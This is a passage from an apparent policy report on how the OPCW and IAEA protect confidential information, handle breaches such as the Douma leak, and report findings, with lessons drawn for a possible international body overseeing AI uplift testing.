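In all other cases, the Council or the Conference must decide whether to release information, for example to bring a serious matter to the United Nations Security Council. The Director-General drafts a proposal, consults those concerned and removes details that the recipient does not need. The recipient must have a clear need to know and be able to protect the information. The Director-General must also get written consent from any state that supplied the information or is its subject. A state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations under the Convention, but the release rules do not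 specify who decides whether a state is doing so.

A release can also require the recipient to return or destroy the material after a set time, or to view it only on a screen during a meeting. An AI body could likewise show its members sensitive test results on screen, so that they could question the testers without keeping a copy. This would suit summary results better than transcripts, which an expert might remember.

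### How much the OPCW holds and what security costs

The Director-General must report every year on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. Under the Policy, this report should estimate how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and distributed, and state how many clearances it granted. The report should also cover releases and any losses. The report on 2025 was on the Executive Council's agenda in March 2026, according to the OPCW (2026).

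The confidentiality and security sections of the OPCW's general annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not give the volume of confidential material or the number of clearances, but other figures give a rough idea of the volume. Member states had 5,502 industrial facilities to declare at the end of 2024. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections that year and 1,923 between 2015 and 2024. Each inspection produces a report, so the Secretariat probably holds more than 1,900 reports from that decade alone.

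The same sections do not give a yearly total for security spending either, but the OPCW does give some costs for improving its headquarters. At the end of 2024, it needed another €6 million to meet the United Nations' minimum standards for physical security. It had set aside €3 million for the front guard house and main gates, and the other €3 million was for a new perimeter fence and equipment to detect intruders. The host country, the Netherlands, had agreed to contribute €1 million of this, but talks about the rest were still continuing three years after an intrusion at the building in December 2021.

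## OPCW breach procedures and leak record

If the laboratory results from the pesticide plant appeared on a competitor's website, the Director-General would have to find out how they got there, act against whoever was responsible and fix the weakness that allowed the leak. Under Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, an investigation comes first, with temporary restrictions on suspects if necessary, and its report can lead to penalties and reforms. The best-documented use of this procedure followed a leak from the OPCW's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Syria. A tribunal later overturned the penalties against one of the two people involved.

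### What starts an investigation

If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if it can, describe the information, when and where the leak happened, and the damage it expects.

The Director-General must also investigate without a complaint if there is "sufficient indication" that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information. The Policy defines this as a reasonable belief based on specific facts. The suspect could be an employee, an outside laboratory or an official of a member government.

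An investigation does not require an actual leak. The Policy distinguishes a breach, which is an unauthorised disclosure, from a violation, which is breaking the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An inspector who left the pesticide results on a train and got them back unopened would have committed a violation. An AI body would need the same rule for uplift transcripts, because proof that a dangerous transcript had leaked might come too late to prevent the harm.

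### The first look at the evidence

The Director-General directs the investigation personally but can assign the work to a senior colleague. The Director-General must immediately tell the states and staff involved, in writing, that the investigation is going ahead.

A preliminary review then establishes whether there is a prima facie case, meaning an allegation with evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to conclude that a violation occurred. In the pesticide example, a leaked page with the number of a copy issued to one analyst would probably be enough, but a competitor's launch of a similar product probably would not, since the competitor could have developed it independently.

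If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General can close the investigation. If there is a prima facie case that affects a state's interests, the Director-General must notify the Executive Council, but can give the Council details only if that state agrees.

Investigators can then examine records, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information. They can also consult the company if its government nominates it. They may not use coercion, and the need-to-know rule also applies to the investigation. Staff must provide the facts they know, but governments must cooperate only "to the extent possible".

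Once there is a prima facie case against a serving employee, the Director-General can remove them from certain duties, block their access to files, stop their pay or, in serious cases, suspend them. The employee should receive a registered letter that explains the decision and how to challenge it.

The Director-General has less power over governments. If the evidence points to a government, the Director-General can ask it to account for its handling of the information and can propose immediate action to the Executive Council, but the Council decides whether to act.

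### Two versions of the report

The Director-General writes two versions of the report on the findings. The full version is confidential and goes only to those directly involved, including any accused employee and any state that made the allegation. The second version leaves out the confidential details, and any member state can ask for it. The Director-General also summarises this version in the annual report on confidentiality. If the investigation finds no breach or violation, the report should clear the accused.

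If there was a breach, the report should assess how serious it was, based on whether the person acted deliberately, which obligations they broke, how much damage they caused or could have caused, and whether anyone gained from the disclosure.

If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full report except the people under investigation. If the investigation stalls, the Director-General can end it and ask the Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes, to consider the case.

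A three-month reporting deadline may be adequate for a dispute over a trade secret, but it would be too slow after the leak of an uplift transcript, when other governments and the AI system's developer might need to act within hours. An AI body would need a separate emergency procedure that did not wait for investigators to assign blame.

### Penalties

| Who appears responsible | What the Director-General can do | What depends on governments |
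|---|---|---|
| Serving employee | Impose discipline under the staff rules; lift immunity in serious cases | Prosecution |
| Former employee | Censure the person in writing, bar them from future OPCW jobs or withdraw financial entitlements; lift any remaining immunity in serious cases | Prosecution |
| Company or private individual | Seek support from the government with jurisdiction | Legal action under national law |
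| Government or its officials | Request details of how it handled the information; take the matter to the Executive Council | Legal action by that government; any further action by the Council |

The 2017 text of the Policy lets the Director-General penalise former staff without first getting a recommendation from the OPCW's Joint Disciplinary Committee. But these penalties may be a weak deterrent. A ban on future employment means little to a retired inspector who doesn't want to return. Losing money from the OPCW's Provident Fund, a staff savings scheme, could hurt more.

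Prosecution is the strongest penalty but the hardest to bring about. National courts normally cannot prosecute employees of international organisations for what they do at work. The Director-General can lift this immunity only if a serious breach has caused damage and investigators have established who was responsible. The employee may be able to appeal.

Even then, a member state can prosecute only if it has jurisdiction and a law that covers the offence. The Policy urges states to make sure prosecutions are possible but leaves each one to decide whether its law applies. If the leaker lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can ask the member states for permission to approach that country's government, but can only encourage it to act.

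The procedure is weakest when a government is responsible for a breach. The government must help the Director-General and take appropriate legal action, which could mean investigating its own intelligence service. The steps Part IX lists for this situation include no automatic penalty for the government, so one that leaked a declaration about the pesticide plant would normally still receive the next one.

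### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission if consultations fail. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. States nominate them and the Conference appoints them, initially for two years. Members act in a personal capacity and cannot hold another office in the OPCW or have financial ties to it. Their expertise includes dispute resolution, international law, data security and the chemical industry.

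Suppose the government of the country where the pesticide plant operates blames the OPCW for the leak, and the OPCW denies responsibility. The Commission first tries to mediate, perhaps through a committee with one member from each region. If the two sides cannot agree, the Commission writes a report on the facts and recommends what to do next, but neither side has to follow the recommendations. The Commission can make a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states and both consent.

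The Policy requires the Commission to report to the Conference each year on how many disputes it has resolved. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever decided one. An accused employee cannot bring a case to the Commission, because its role is to settle disputes involving states.

An AI body could copy the Commission's mix of expertise and even regional balance. But a government that suspected a rival of leaking its test results would probably want more than a recommendation, especially if the rival could ignore it.

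### Who pays for a leak

Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for confidentiality breaches by its staff. If an inspector sold a company's pesticide recipe and the company lost €50 million, it could not recover the money from the OPCW. It could try to sue the inspector if the Director-General lifted the inspector's immunity, but few inspectors could pay that much.

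One practical argument for this rule is that members fund the OPCW, so they would ultimately pay any damages. Trade secrets can be extremely valuable, and a single successful claim could take money away from inspections.

The argument against exempting the OPCW from paying for leaks is that the company has to bear the loss, even though it had no choice about admitting the inspectors and little control over how the OPCW stored its data. The exemption also gives the OPCW less financial reason to invest in security. The Policy leaves compensation to individual governments, so two companies with the same loss could be treated very differently depending on where they are based. The Policy does allow the OPCW and its members to develop more specific arrangements, so a compensation fund paid for by governments might be possible.

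A compensation fund could also help an AI company whose training methods leaked. It would help much less if a dangerous transcript leaked, because a later attack would be hard to trace to the leak and money could not undo the harm.

### The Douma leak

Dozens of people died in Douma, a town on the edge of Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria later that month. Syria and its ally Russia said the attack was staged.

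The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no authority to say who was responsible. In its final report, published on 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

About ten weeks later, an internal OPCW document contradicting part of this account appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group that disputed the case against the Syrian government. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) identifies the document's author as Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and argued that they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. This suggested that rebels had faked the attack.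 Al-Bab, whose author strongly rejects that theory, reports that the OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the leak, shortly before his contract ended.

The Director-General opened an investigation in July 2019, with the Deputy Director-General in charge. Outside investigators interviewed 29 current and former staff and other witnesses, and examined documents, emails and other electronic evidence. The investigation lasted until February 2020, well beyond the three months after which the Policy calls for a progress report.

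### What the investigators found

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two former officials Inspectors A and B. Al-Bab identifies them as Henderson and Brendan Whelan, a chemist who helped write the mission's interim report, published in mid-2018.

According to the OPCW, Henderson had a minor supporting role in the Douma mission. In July 2018, without permission, he contacted companies about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He then engaged university professors and told them that the OPCW had officially hired them. More than a month later, after he promised to give the university only public information, a senior official who did not know about the earlier instruction gave him written permission.

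Henderson gave the professors a USB drive that he said contained nothing confidential. Investigators later found documents and images on it that were HIGHLY PROTECTED at the time. He also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal email account, and he showed his assessment to at least seven OPCW employees who had no need to know its contents.

Other people could have refused Henderson permission to work with the university, but he only had to persuade one official who did not know the full story. An AI body could reduce this risk by requiring every outside expert to get approval from a single office that keeps a record of refusals.

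Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018 but continued to approach its staff about Douma. The OPCW found that he had discussed HIGHLY PROTECTED information with some people who did not need to know it. He also knew about Henderson's assessment before it was published, although Henderson completed it more than five months after Whelan left.

The investigators could not establish who gave the assessment to the website. They found insufficient evidence that either man had done so, and noted that Henderson refused to identify everyone he had shown it to.

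The OPCW accused both men of refusing to cooperate. It had offered to bring each man to The Hague, at its own expense, to read and comment on a draft of the report. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered inconsistent with its procedures. Al-Bab describes Whelan's response as a series of questions and demands about the procedure and scope of the investigation. Since both men had left, the OPCW could no longer put pressure on them by suspending them or stopping their salaries.

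The OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated" and considered them serious, explaining that others had used Henderson's document to question its competence and credibility. This is a risky basis for judging severity, because justified criticism can also damage an organisation's credibility. The transfer of HIGHLY PROTECTED files to outsiders was a stronger reason to consider Henderson's conduct serious.

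### The inspectors' case

Whelan and his supporters argue that the OPCW suppressed valid scientific dissent and then used its secrecy rules to punish the dissenters. Their main evidence concerns German military toxicologists whom OPCW staff consulted in June 2018. According to *‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026), the toxicologists thought that the victims' apparently rapid deaths and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning, and they raised the possibility of a staged attack. Maté, a journalist who has long supported the inspectors, relies partly on leaked documents for this account.

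The mission's final report left out the toxicologists' opinion and did not mention that the OPCW had consulted them. Whelan (2026) also objects that the report omitted evidence that some chlorinated chemicals in samples from Douma were at levels expected in nature.

Whelan says he raised his concerns internally before any documents appeared online. He wrote to the Director-General in March and April 2019 and tried to arrange a meeting. In June the Director-General reminded him of his secrecy agreement but, according to Whelan, did not address any of his concerns.

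In August Whelan wrote to two colleagues who had gone with him to see the toxicologists. The Director-General's chief of cabinet told the colleagues that the instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan says he learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak. The investigation had begun in July, before he wrote to them, which suggests that it was not retaliation for his doing so.

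He took his complaint outside the OPCW in October 2019, when he presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks then published ten documents over several weeks.

### The OPCW's reply

The Director-General told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW said that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report, and that he left near the start of the seven months in which the mission did most of its analysis. The mission also consulted three independent experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, whose assessments of the cylinders Henderson had not seen.

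A separate OPCW team later investigated who was responsible for the attack and in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the team also tested several theories supported by Russia, including the claim that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, but could not substantiate them. A toxicologist who advised the team considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos.

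The later investigation is substantial evidence against the claim that rebels staged the attack, but it does not explain why the 2019 report left out the German toxicologists. Maté reports that the OPCW acknowledged the omission during Whelan's legal case and said the information was HIGHLY PROTECTED. He treats this as an admission of a cover-up, but it shows only that the OPCW withheld the information, not why it did so. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW kept the experts it consulted anonymous to protect them from outside interference.

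The OPCW could probably have disclosed that some toxicologists disagreed without identifying them. Al-Bab criticizes the inspectors but acknowledges that the lack of transparency made it easier for activists to accuse the OPCW of choosing evidence to fit a conclusion.

An AI body could face a similar dispute if a grader thought the published result of an uplift test was too low because colleagues had marked several useful answers as failures. The grader could prove this to the public only by disclosing the answers, which might be dangerous. The OPCW's definition of a breach makes no exception for someone trying to expose wrongdoing, and the Director-General supervises both the organisation and the investigation into leaks from it. An AI body would need independent reviewers with access to the full test record, and a rule that reporting a concern to them is never a breach.

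### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment at the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes involving international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025, but the ruling got little attention until the end of April 2026.

The tribunal found that the OPCW had violated Whelan's right to due process. It set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, according to kevorkalmassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, an online interview sympathetic to him. Al-Bab reports that he had initially sought €350,000.

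L'Antidiplomatico's *Douma. L’OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, another account sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW never formally notified him of the charges or gave him the full investigation report. Under the Policy, people directly involved in an investigation, including accused staff, should receive that report. If the account is accurate, the OPCW failed to follow an important part of its own procedure.

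L'Antidiplomatico also reports that, in its case before the tribunal, the OPCW stopped accusing Whelan of involvement in the leak and argued instead that he had broken the secrecy rules by sending internal emails about the handling of the Douma report. Maté reports that the OPCW also objected to Whelan's letters to the Director-General, because they contained the toxicologists' information.

The ruling cancelled Whelan's censure and his lifetime ban from working at the OPCW. It did not settle the dispute over what happened in Douma, and a finding that the OPCW treated him unfairly does not show that he handled confidential information properly. It is unclear whether Henderson's punishment still stands. L'Antidiplomatico reports that the OPCW must remove the investigation report from its website, but Al-Bab found it still there in May 2026.

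An AI body would have to give accused employees enough evidence to defend themselves, even when the evidence is dangerous. It could let them and their lawyers read it in a secure room without taking copies. The OPCW similarly offered to let Whelan read the draft report in The Hague, but this apparently did not make up for the other failures.

### What the investigation achieved

The investigation gave the OPCW a detailed account of how Henderson had obtained outside help and taken confidential files out of the organisation. As a result, the OPCW announced that all staff would have to take confidentiality training and declare each year that they understand their obligations. It began reviewing its Policy and its manual of procedures, and comparing them with the practices of six other international organisations. It also reviewed its code of conduct.

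The investigation did not identify who gave the assessment to the website, so the OPCW could not punish anyone for that disclosure. The OPCW also could not recover the document, because anyone could copy it once it was online. The investigation did not stop further leaks either, since WikiLeaks published its ten documents while it was still under way.

This failure would matter more for an uplift transcript that contained accurate instructions for part of a weapon. The OPCW could respond to the Douma documents by publishing more evidence and arguing that Henderson was wrong, but no rebuttal would make weapon instructions less useful.

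### Leaks and intrusions involving governments

Outsiders also threaten the OPCW's secrets. In April 2018, according to Al-Bab, four Russian intelligence agents tried to break into its computer network from just outside its headquarters, but the authorities caught them. The Director-General said there had been earlier attempts to target the organisation. The OPCW was then investigating the Douma attack and the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain, two cases in which Russia had a strong interest.

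It is unclear whether the intrusion at the headquarters building in December 2021 exposed any confidential information.

Russia may also have seen Henderson's assessment before it appeared online. More than two weeks earlier, in a letter to the OPCW on 26 April 2019, Russia made points about the cylinders that Al-Bab considers remarkably similar to Henderson's. The similarity suggests that Russia had seen the assessment but does not prove it, because Russian experts could have reached the same conclusions from photographs and other evidence.

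A disclosure by Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, is less doubtful. The day after the attempted intrusion in April 2018, he publicly read from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. The laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that does not normally kill. Lavrov suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals, rather than the Novichok nerve agent that Britain and the OPCW had identified. It is unclear how Russia obtained the report or whether the OPCW investigated the disclosure.

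A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample, unrelated to the Skripals, that it had included to check the laboratory's work. Lavrov had disclosed a real result but misrepresented its meaning, and the OPCW had to reveal part of its quality control to correct him.

Governments could misuse the records of an uplift test in the same way. In the earlier example with 100 graduates, a government could leak successful answers from the group that worked without the AI system and present them as evidence that a rival's system was dangerous. To show that the claim was false, the testers might have to disclose who wrote each answer and how they ran the test.

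## How the IAEA protects safeguards information

The IAEA shares far less with its members than the OPCW does. A country reports its nuclear material to the Secretariat in Vienna, which checks the report and normally gives other governments only its conclusions. This leaves a careless or hostile government with less to leak, but it also means that every government has to take much of the Secretariat's work on trust.

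### The legal rules

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute bans staff from disclosing secrets. The ban also applies to guards, who might come across a file they have no reason to read. The article sets no classification levels, time limit or penalties.

The 1965 safeguards system, INFCIRC/66, added a need-to-know rule. Staff may share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues the Director General has authorised to receive it because they need it for their safeguards work. The agency itself may not publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The main exception is that it may give the Board of Governors specific information about a country, but only as far as safeguards require. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces this text and its two successors.

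Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for agreements covering all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, keeps the 1965 rules' ban on disclosing safeguards information but tightens one exception. The 1965 rules let the Board publish summarised lists of items under safeguards without asking the countries concerned. Paragraph 5 requires those countries' agreement before the Board publishes even summarised information about their nuclear material.

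The Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) is the template for the extra agreement that followed the Iraq discovery. Its Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of confidential information. The regime must include principles and measures for handling this information, employment conditions that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. By the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. States without one probably benefit too, because Article 15 covers all confidential information that reaches the agency.

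### Why governments wanted Article 15

Article 15 seems to have been prompted by governments' worries about the new protocol rather than by a leak. The protocol would require them to hand over much more information, some of it about private companies that nuclear regulators did not normally supervise. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) wrote in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that they knew of no case in which the IAEA had violated its duty of secrecy under INFCIRC/153.

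The Secretariat's first two drafts had no article on confidentiality. Mexico asked for one in March 1996, and the third draft included a single sentence promising a stringent regime. Japan objected that the sentence provided no mechanism, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on the subject.

The Secretariat agreed to add detail but did not want to fix the procedures in the protocol, because the procedures would need constant updating. The negotiators accepted this, so Article 15 lists the subjects that the rules must cover and leaves the content of those rules to the Secretariat and the Board.

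Several stronger proposals failed. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the agency's responsibility for a leak, and South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime. The article's main headings closely follow Japan's proposal, but the annual report to the Board that Japan wanted became a periodic review.

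The negotiators also disagreed about how much information the article should protect. Britain wanted to remove wording that extended the article beyond the new protocol. Iran, the United States and others insisted on keeping that wording so that the same strict rules would apply to everything the agency learned.

An AI body would also have to decide how much detail to put in its founding treaty. Treaty rules are hard to weaken but also hard to update when someone finds a new way to break into a computer. One compromise is to combine a treaty annex with a separate policy, as the OPCW does.

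### Secrets that stay at the facility

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs. A state can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design documents on the state's own premises. The state then does not have to send the documents to Vienna, as long as inspectors can easily examine them again.

In the United States, a company that wants this kind of protection must identify the document and explain its reasons in full. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then weighs the company's competitive position and other concerns against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. Because the NRC reviews each request, it is harder for a company to withhold documents from inspectors out of habit.

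The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, which means a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", such as details of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The last reason is especially relevant to uplift tests because it lets a state keep information from inspectors on the grounds that the information could help someone make a weapon. The OPCW's rules, by contrast, let a state hide only things unrelated to chemical weapons.

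The negotiators rejected broader exceptions for "classified information" and "national security interests", which a state could have stretched to cover almost anything. The state still decides which items are sensitive, but managed access must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the negotiators understood that the IAEA would decide what was necessary.

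At an enrichment plant, inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves without learning exactly how the centrifuges work. Reviewers of an uplift test would need a comparable check that does not require reading the dangerous answers.

### Staff, cameras and samples

*Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, which Aparo wrote when he headed the safeguards department, reports that more than 900 people from 95 countries work on safeguards. Some inevitably work alongside citizens of countries that their own governments distrust. States can reject a proposed inspector, which gives them some control over who visits their facilities. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

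The need-to-know principle conflicts with how the IAEA's evaluators work. Aparo explains that the inspection and technical analysis divisions evaluate all the relevant information together. An analyst who saw only one plant's accounts might miss a connection with an unusual import or a new building elsewhere in the country. However, giving a team all the information about a country means the team could leak all of it.

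The IAEA does not appear to have published definitions of its internal classification levels comparable to the OPCW's. Some of its markings appear on Board papers. For example, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", although it mostly explains general policy.

Much of the agency's information comes from equipment such as cameras, seals and measuring devices. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must permit and protect communications between inspectors and headquarters, including automatic transmissions from this equipment. After consulting the state, the agency can use satellite links and other communication systems that the state does not use. The arrangements must take account of commercial secrets and sensitive design information.

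Encryption stops outsiders from reading these transmissions, which mainly benefits the inspected state. The agency also authenticates the data by checking that it came from the right device and that nobody has altered it. The agency needs this check because the state is the party most likely to tamper with the data.

The IAEA (2014) has guidance for governments on secure electronic mailboxes, where a plant operator can deposit records before learning when inspectors will arrive. This makes it harder to adjust the figures for a particular visit. A laboratory running uplift tests could similarly deposit its transcripts before reviewers chose which ones to examine.

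Environmental samples need a different kind of protection because the agency sends some of them to outside laboratories. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles, which can show whether a plant has handled undeclared nuclear material. The agency has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but also sends portions of samples to laboratories in member states. It identifies these portions by code number so that the outside chemists can measure the particles without being told which country they came from.

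The codes make it harder for a laboratory to leak a particular country's results or change them to help an ally. An experienced chemist might still guess the type of plant from the particles, which could reveal the country because only a few countries have some types. Sending portions of a sample to more than one laboratory helps the agency catch errors or manipulation.

### One accounting report, from plant to Board

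Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. For safeguards purposes it is a "material balance area", a place where the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The plant starts the year with 40 tonnes of uranium, receives 100 tonnes and ships 95 tonnes, so its books show 45 tonnes left. A physical count finds 44.9 tonnes.

The missing 100 kilograms is called "material unaccounted for". It does not prove theft, because no plant can weigh and sample that much uranium perfectly. If measurement errors could explain a difference of up to 300 kilograms, the gap is unremarkable. But a small theft could cause the same gap, which is one reason the agency also uses cameras and seals.

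The government sends the plant's figures to the Secretariat. Inspectors make their own measurements, and under INFCIRC/153 the agency states how much material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error. According to the IAEA (2013), this accounting is the primary basis for concluding that a country has not diverted declared material. If the country has an Additional Protocol, evaluators also look for signs of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

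The inspected country gets some of the results, but it may see only part of the case for or against it. Under the protocol, the agency must inform the country of verification activities within 60 days, and of results concerning any question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them. It must also send its conclusions every year. Argentina wanted the agency to include the analysis behind those conclusions, but the final text does not require this. The Secretariat told the negotiators that it did not usually report detailed inspection results unless it had found a discrepancy or another problem.

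The IAEA's Board of Governors receives an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which combines findings from individual sites, such as a fuel plant, into conclusions about groups of countries. The report for 2007 covered 82 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 47 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 35, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

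The agency also discloses when it cannot assess a country. JNMCC (2022), a Japanese summary of the agency's safeguards conclusions for 2020, reports that the agency drew no conclusion for 10 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not brought the required safeguards agreement into force.

The IAEA words its public conclusions carefully. In a press release on its work in 1997, the agency reported that it found no indication that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material (IAEA, 1998). This is weaker than saying that nobody had, and the agency acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

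| Reader | What they normally see about the fuel plant |
|---|---|
| The plant's government | Its own records and report, and the agency's statements about its inspections and conclusions |
| IAEA staff whose work requires it | The report, inspectors' measurements and other relevant information about the country |
| Board of Governors | A conclusion about a group of countries, with details of one country only if safeguards require them |
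| Other governments and the public | General conclusions without the plant's figures |

### Conclusions instead of declarations

IAEA members generally cannot check a neighbour's accounting reports, whereas OPCW members can look for mistakes in a neighbour's declarations. An IAEA member that doubts the agency's conclusion about a neighbour therefore has to rely on its own intelligence or on questions to the Secretariat.

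The IAEA's own staff can still compare information from different countries. Under the Additional Protocol, a country reports its exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter. If the agency asks, the importing country must confirm what the exporter reported.

The IAEA's approach would suit uplift tests better in one respect, because a transcript that never leaves the Secretariat cannot leak from the foreign ministry of a country that did not need it. But governments accept the IAEA's conclusions partly because its methods rely on physical measurements that other experts understand and could in principle repeat. An AI body that published only "no indication of significant uplift" would first have to convince governments that its tests could detect significant uplift.

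### Country reports

The main exception to reporting by conclusion applies when a country's compliance is in doubt. INFCIRC/153 lets the Secretariat give the Board the specific information it needs to decide whether to act. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, it can report the matter more widely, but must first give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Rockwood notes that under the Statute, a report of non-compliance goes to all IAEA members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

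In its implementation report for 2019, the IAEA (2020) says it developed a new safeguards approach for "one State" without naming the country. The same report does name Iran and North Korea when it describes the agency's work on their nuclear programmes.

Country reports can be technical. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the Director General named the Yongbyon nuclear site in a September 2022 report on North Korea and said inspectors had had no access to it since April 2009. The agency therefore could not confirm whether the facilities were operating or what they were for. It used satellite images and public information to describe the country's nuclear facilities, including uranium mining. A report like this reveals few inspection secrets because the agency has no recent inspections to draw on.

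Reports on Iran have revealed more of what inspectors learned on site, including the amount of uranium at each enrichment level and the number and type of centrifuges at named plants. A state under suspicion thus loses some of the confidentiality that other states keep. Some of the Iran reports have also leaked from the Board to the press.

A report of how much enriched uranium a country has can show how close it might be to a weapon without revealing how to enrich uranium. An AI body could similarly give its governing board an uplift score and the reasons for concern without the transcripts. That would be enough if the accused government disputed only how serious the result was. But if the government claimed that the graders had mistaken useless answers for useful ones, someone would have to examine the answers.

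### Intelligence supplied by governments

Some of the most important information about a hidden weapons programme comes from other governments' intelligence services. Article VIII of the Statute invites members to give the agency whatever information they think would help it. But the same article requires the agency to make that information available in an accessible form, so its drafters were probably thinking of scientific cooperation, not secret intelligence.

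The dispute over Iran shows how secrecy can limit an accused state's access to the evidence against it. In the 2000s, several governments gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Iran had carried out studies related to nuclear weapons. Iran said the documents were forgeries and complained that it could not examine copies of many of them. The governments that supplied them had restricted what the agency could share, presumably to protect their sources.

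Iran's complaint has some merit. An accused government that sees only a summary or a few pages on a screen cannot test the paper, trace the file's origin or check whether a named official was present. A rival could also exploit the arrangement by supplying a forgery and refusing to let the accused government study it.

In an August 2009 report to the Board, the Director General replied that the information seemed to come from several sources over different periods, was generally consistent, and was detailed enough that Iran needed to address it. He also acknowledged that the suppliers' restrictions were making it harder to discuss the material with Iran.

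Agreement between several sources is good evidence if they are independent, but much weaker if two intelligence services relied on the same informant or copied from each other. Neither Iran nor the public could rule this out. However, a rule limiting the agency to evidence it was free to share would probably stop governments from supplying their best information.

The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to let a state clarify a question or inconsistency before the agency draws a conclusion about it, but does not entitle the state to see the original evidence. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025.

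The IAEA can best protect its intelligence sources by using their information to decide where to look, then collecting evidence that it can share. If a government claims that a warehouse once held centrifuges, inspectors can ask to take environmental samples there. The agency can then discuss the laboratory results with the accused state without revealing who suggested the warehouse. This fails if the state refuses access or has already removed the evidence.

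An AI body could do the same if a government gave it a transcript that supposedly came from a rival's secret AI system. It could ask to test the system and base any accusation on its own results. It would need access to the system, though, and a way to check that the version it received was the one that produced the transcript.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public texts require the IAEA to protect safeguards information but give few details of how it does so. Those are in Board papers and internal documents. Rosenthal and colleagues list five Board papers on the confidentiality regime, dated between February 1997 and February 2002, one of which includes notices to staff about their obligations. The Board generally endorsed the regime described in the first paper but asked the Secretariat to consider members' suggestions and submit a supplement.

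These papers do not appear to be public, unlike the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees can open a country's file, who sets its classification level, how often anyone audits access, or when the agency destroys old material. They also cannot tell whether the rules still suit the agency's computer systems. Aparo reports that the agency completed a major modernisation of its safeguards information technology in 2018, 16 years after the last Board paper on the list.

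Some of this secrecy makes sense, since a detailed description of the computer defences could help an intruder. Secrecy is harder to justify for general rules, such as those on who may authorise access, because the OPCW publishes its own without obvious harm.

The agency's plans for individual countries are also internal. Each sets out the safeguards objectives for one country and how the agency will meet them. In 2014 the agency had such plans in effect for 53 states, and by the end of 2019 it had developed them for 131, which together held 97% of the nuclear material under comprehensive agreements. It consults each country about its plan and promises to treat countries with the same type of agreement consistently and without discrimination. But a government that suspects the agency of inspecting it more strictly than its neighbour cannot compare the two plans.

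## IAEA breach procedures and leak record

If a newspaper published the uranium figures from the hypothetical fuel plant, the plant's government would want to know who leaked them and what the IAEA would do next. Public texts give only part of the answer, because the breach procedures that Article 15 requires are in two unpublished Board papers, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959.

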